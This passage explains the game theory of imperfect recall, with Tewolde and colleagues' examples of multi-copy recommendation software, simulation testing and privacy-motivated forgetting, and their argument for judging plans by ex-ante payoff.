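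Game theorists can treat a team whose members cannot communicate as one agent that forgets what one member saw when another acts. Such a team has less choice about what it forgets. The agent isn't absentminded, so at least one of its best plans involves no randomising, but finding such a plan can still be NP-hard.

Software that runs in many copies is closer to the driver's case. Tewolde and colleagues imagine a recommendation system that runs on many phones and cannot contact its operator or the other phones during the day. The operator wants to learn which content people like. If every copy follows the same fixed rule, all users see the same content and the operator learns little, so each copy should choose at random. A program that its developers test in simulation is in a similar position if it cannot tell whether it is being tested and cannot remember earlier tests.

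Privacy can also require forgetting. A driving assistant that takes over when a person makes a serious mistake has to judge how well that person drives, but may not be allowed to store information about them. An inventor might let an AI agent evaluate an idea for an investor if the agent will forget it when no deal follows. In such cases, the designer knows what the agent will forget and can choose its plan before it acts. Tewolde and colleagues therefore argue that for AI systems and teams, the right measure of a plan is its payoff judged from the outset, even if each copy or team member can change only its own part of the plan.
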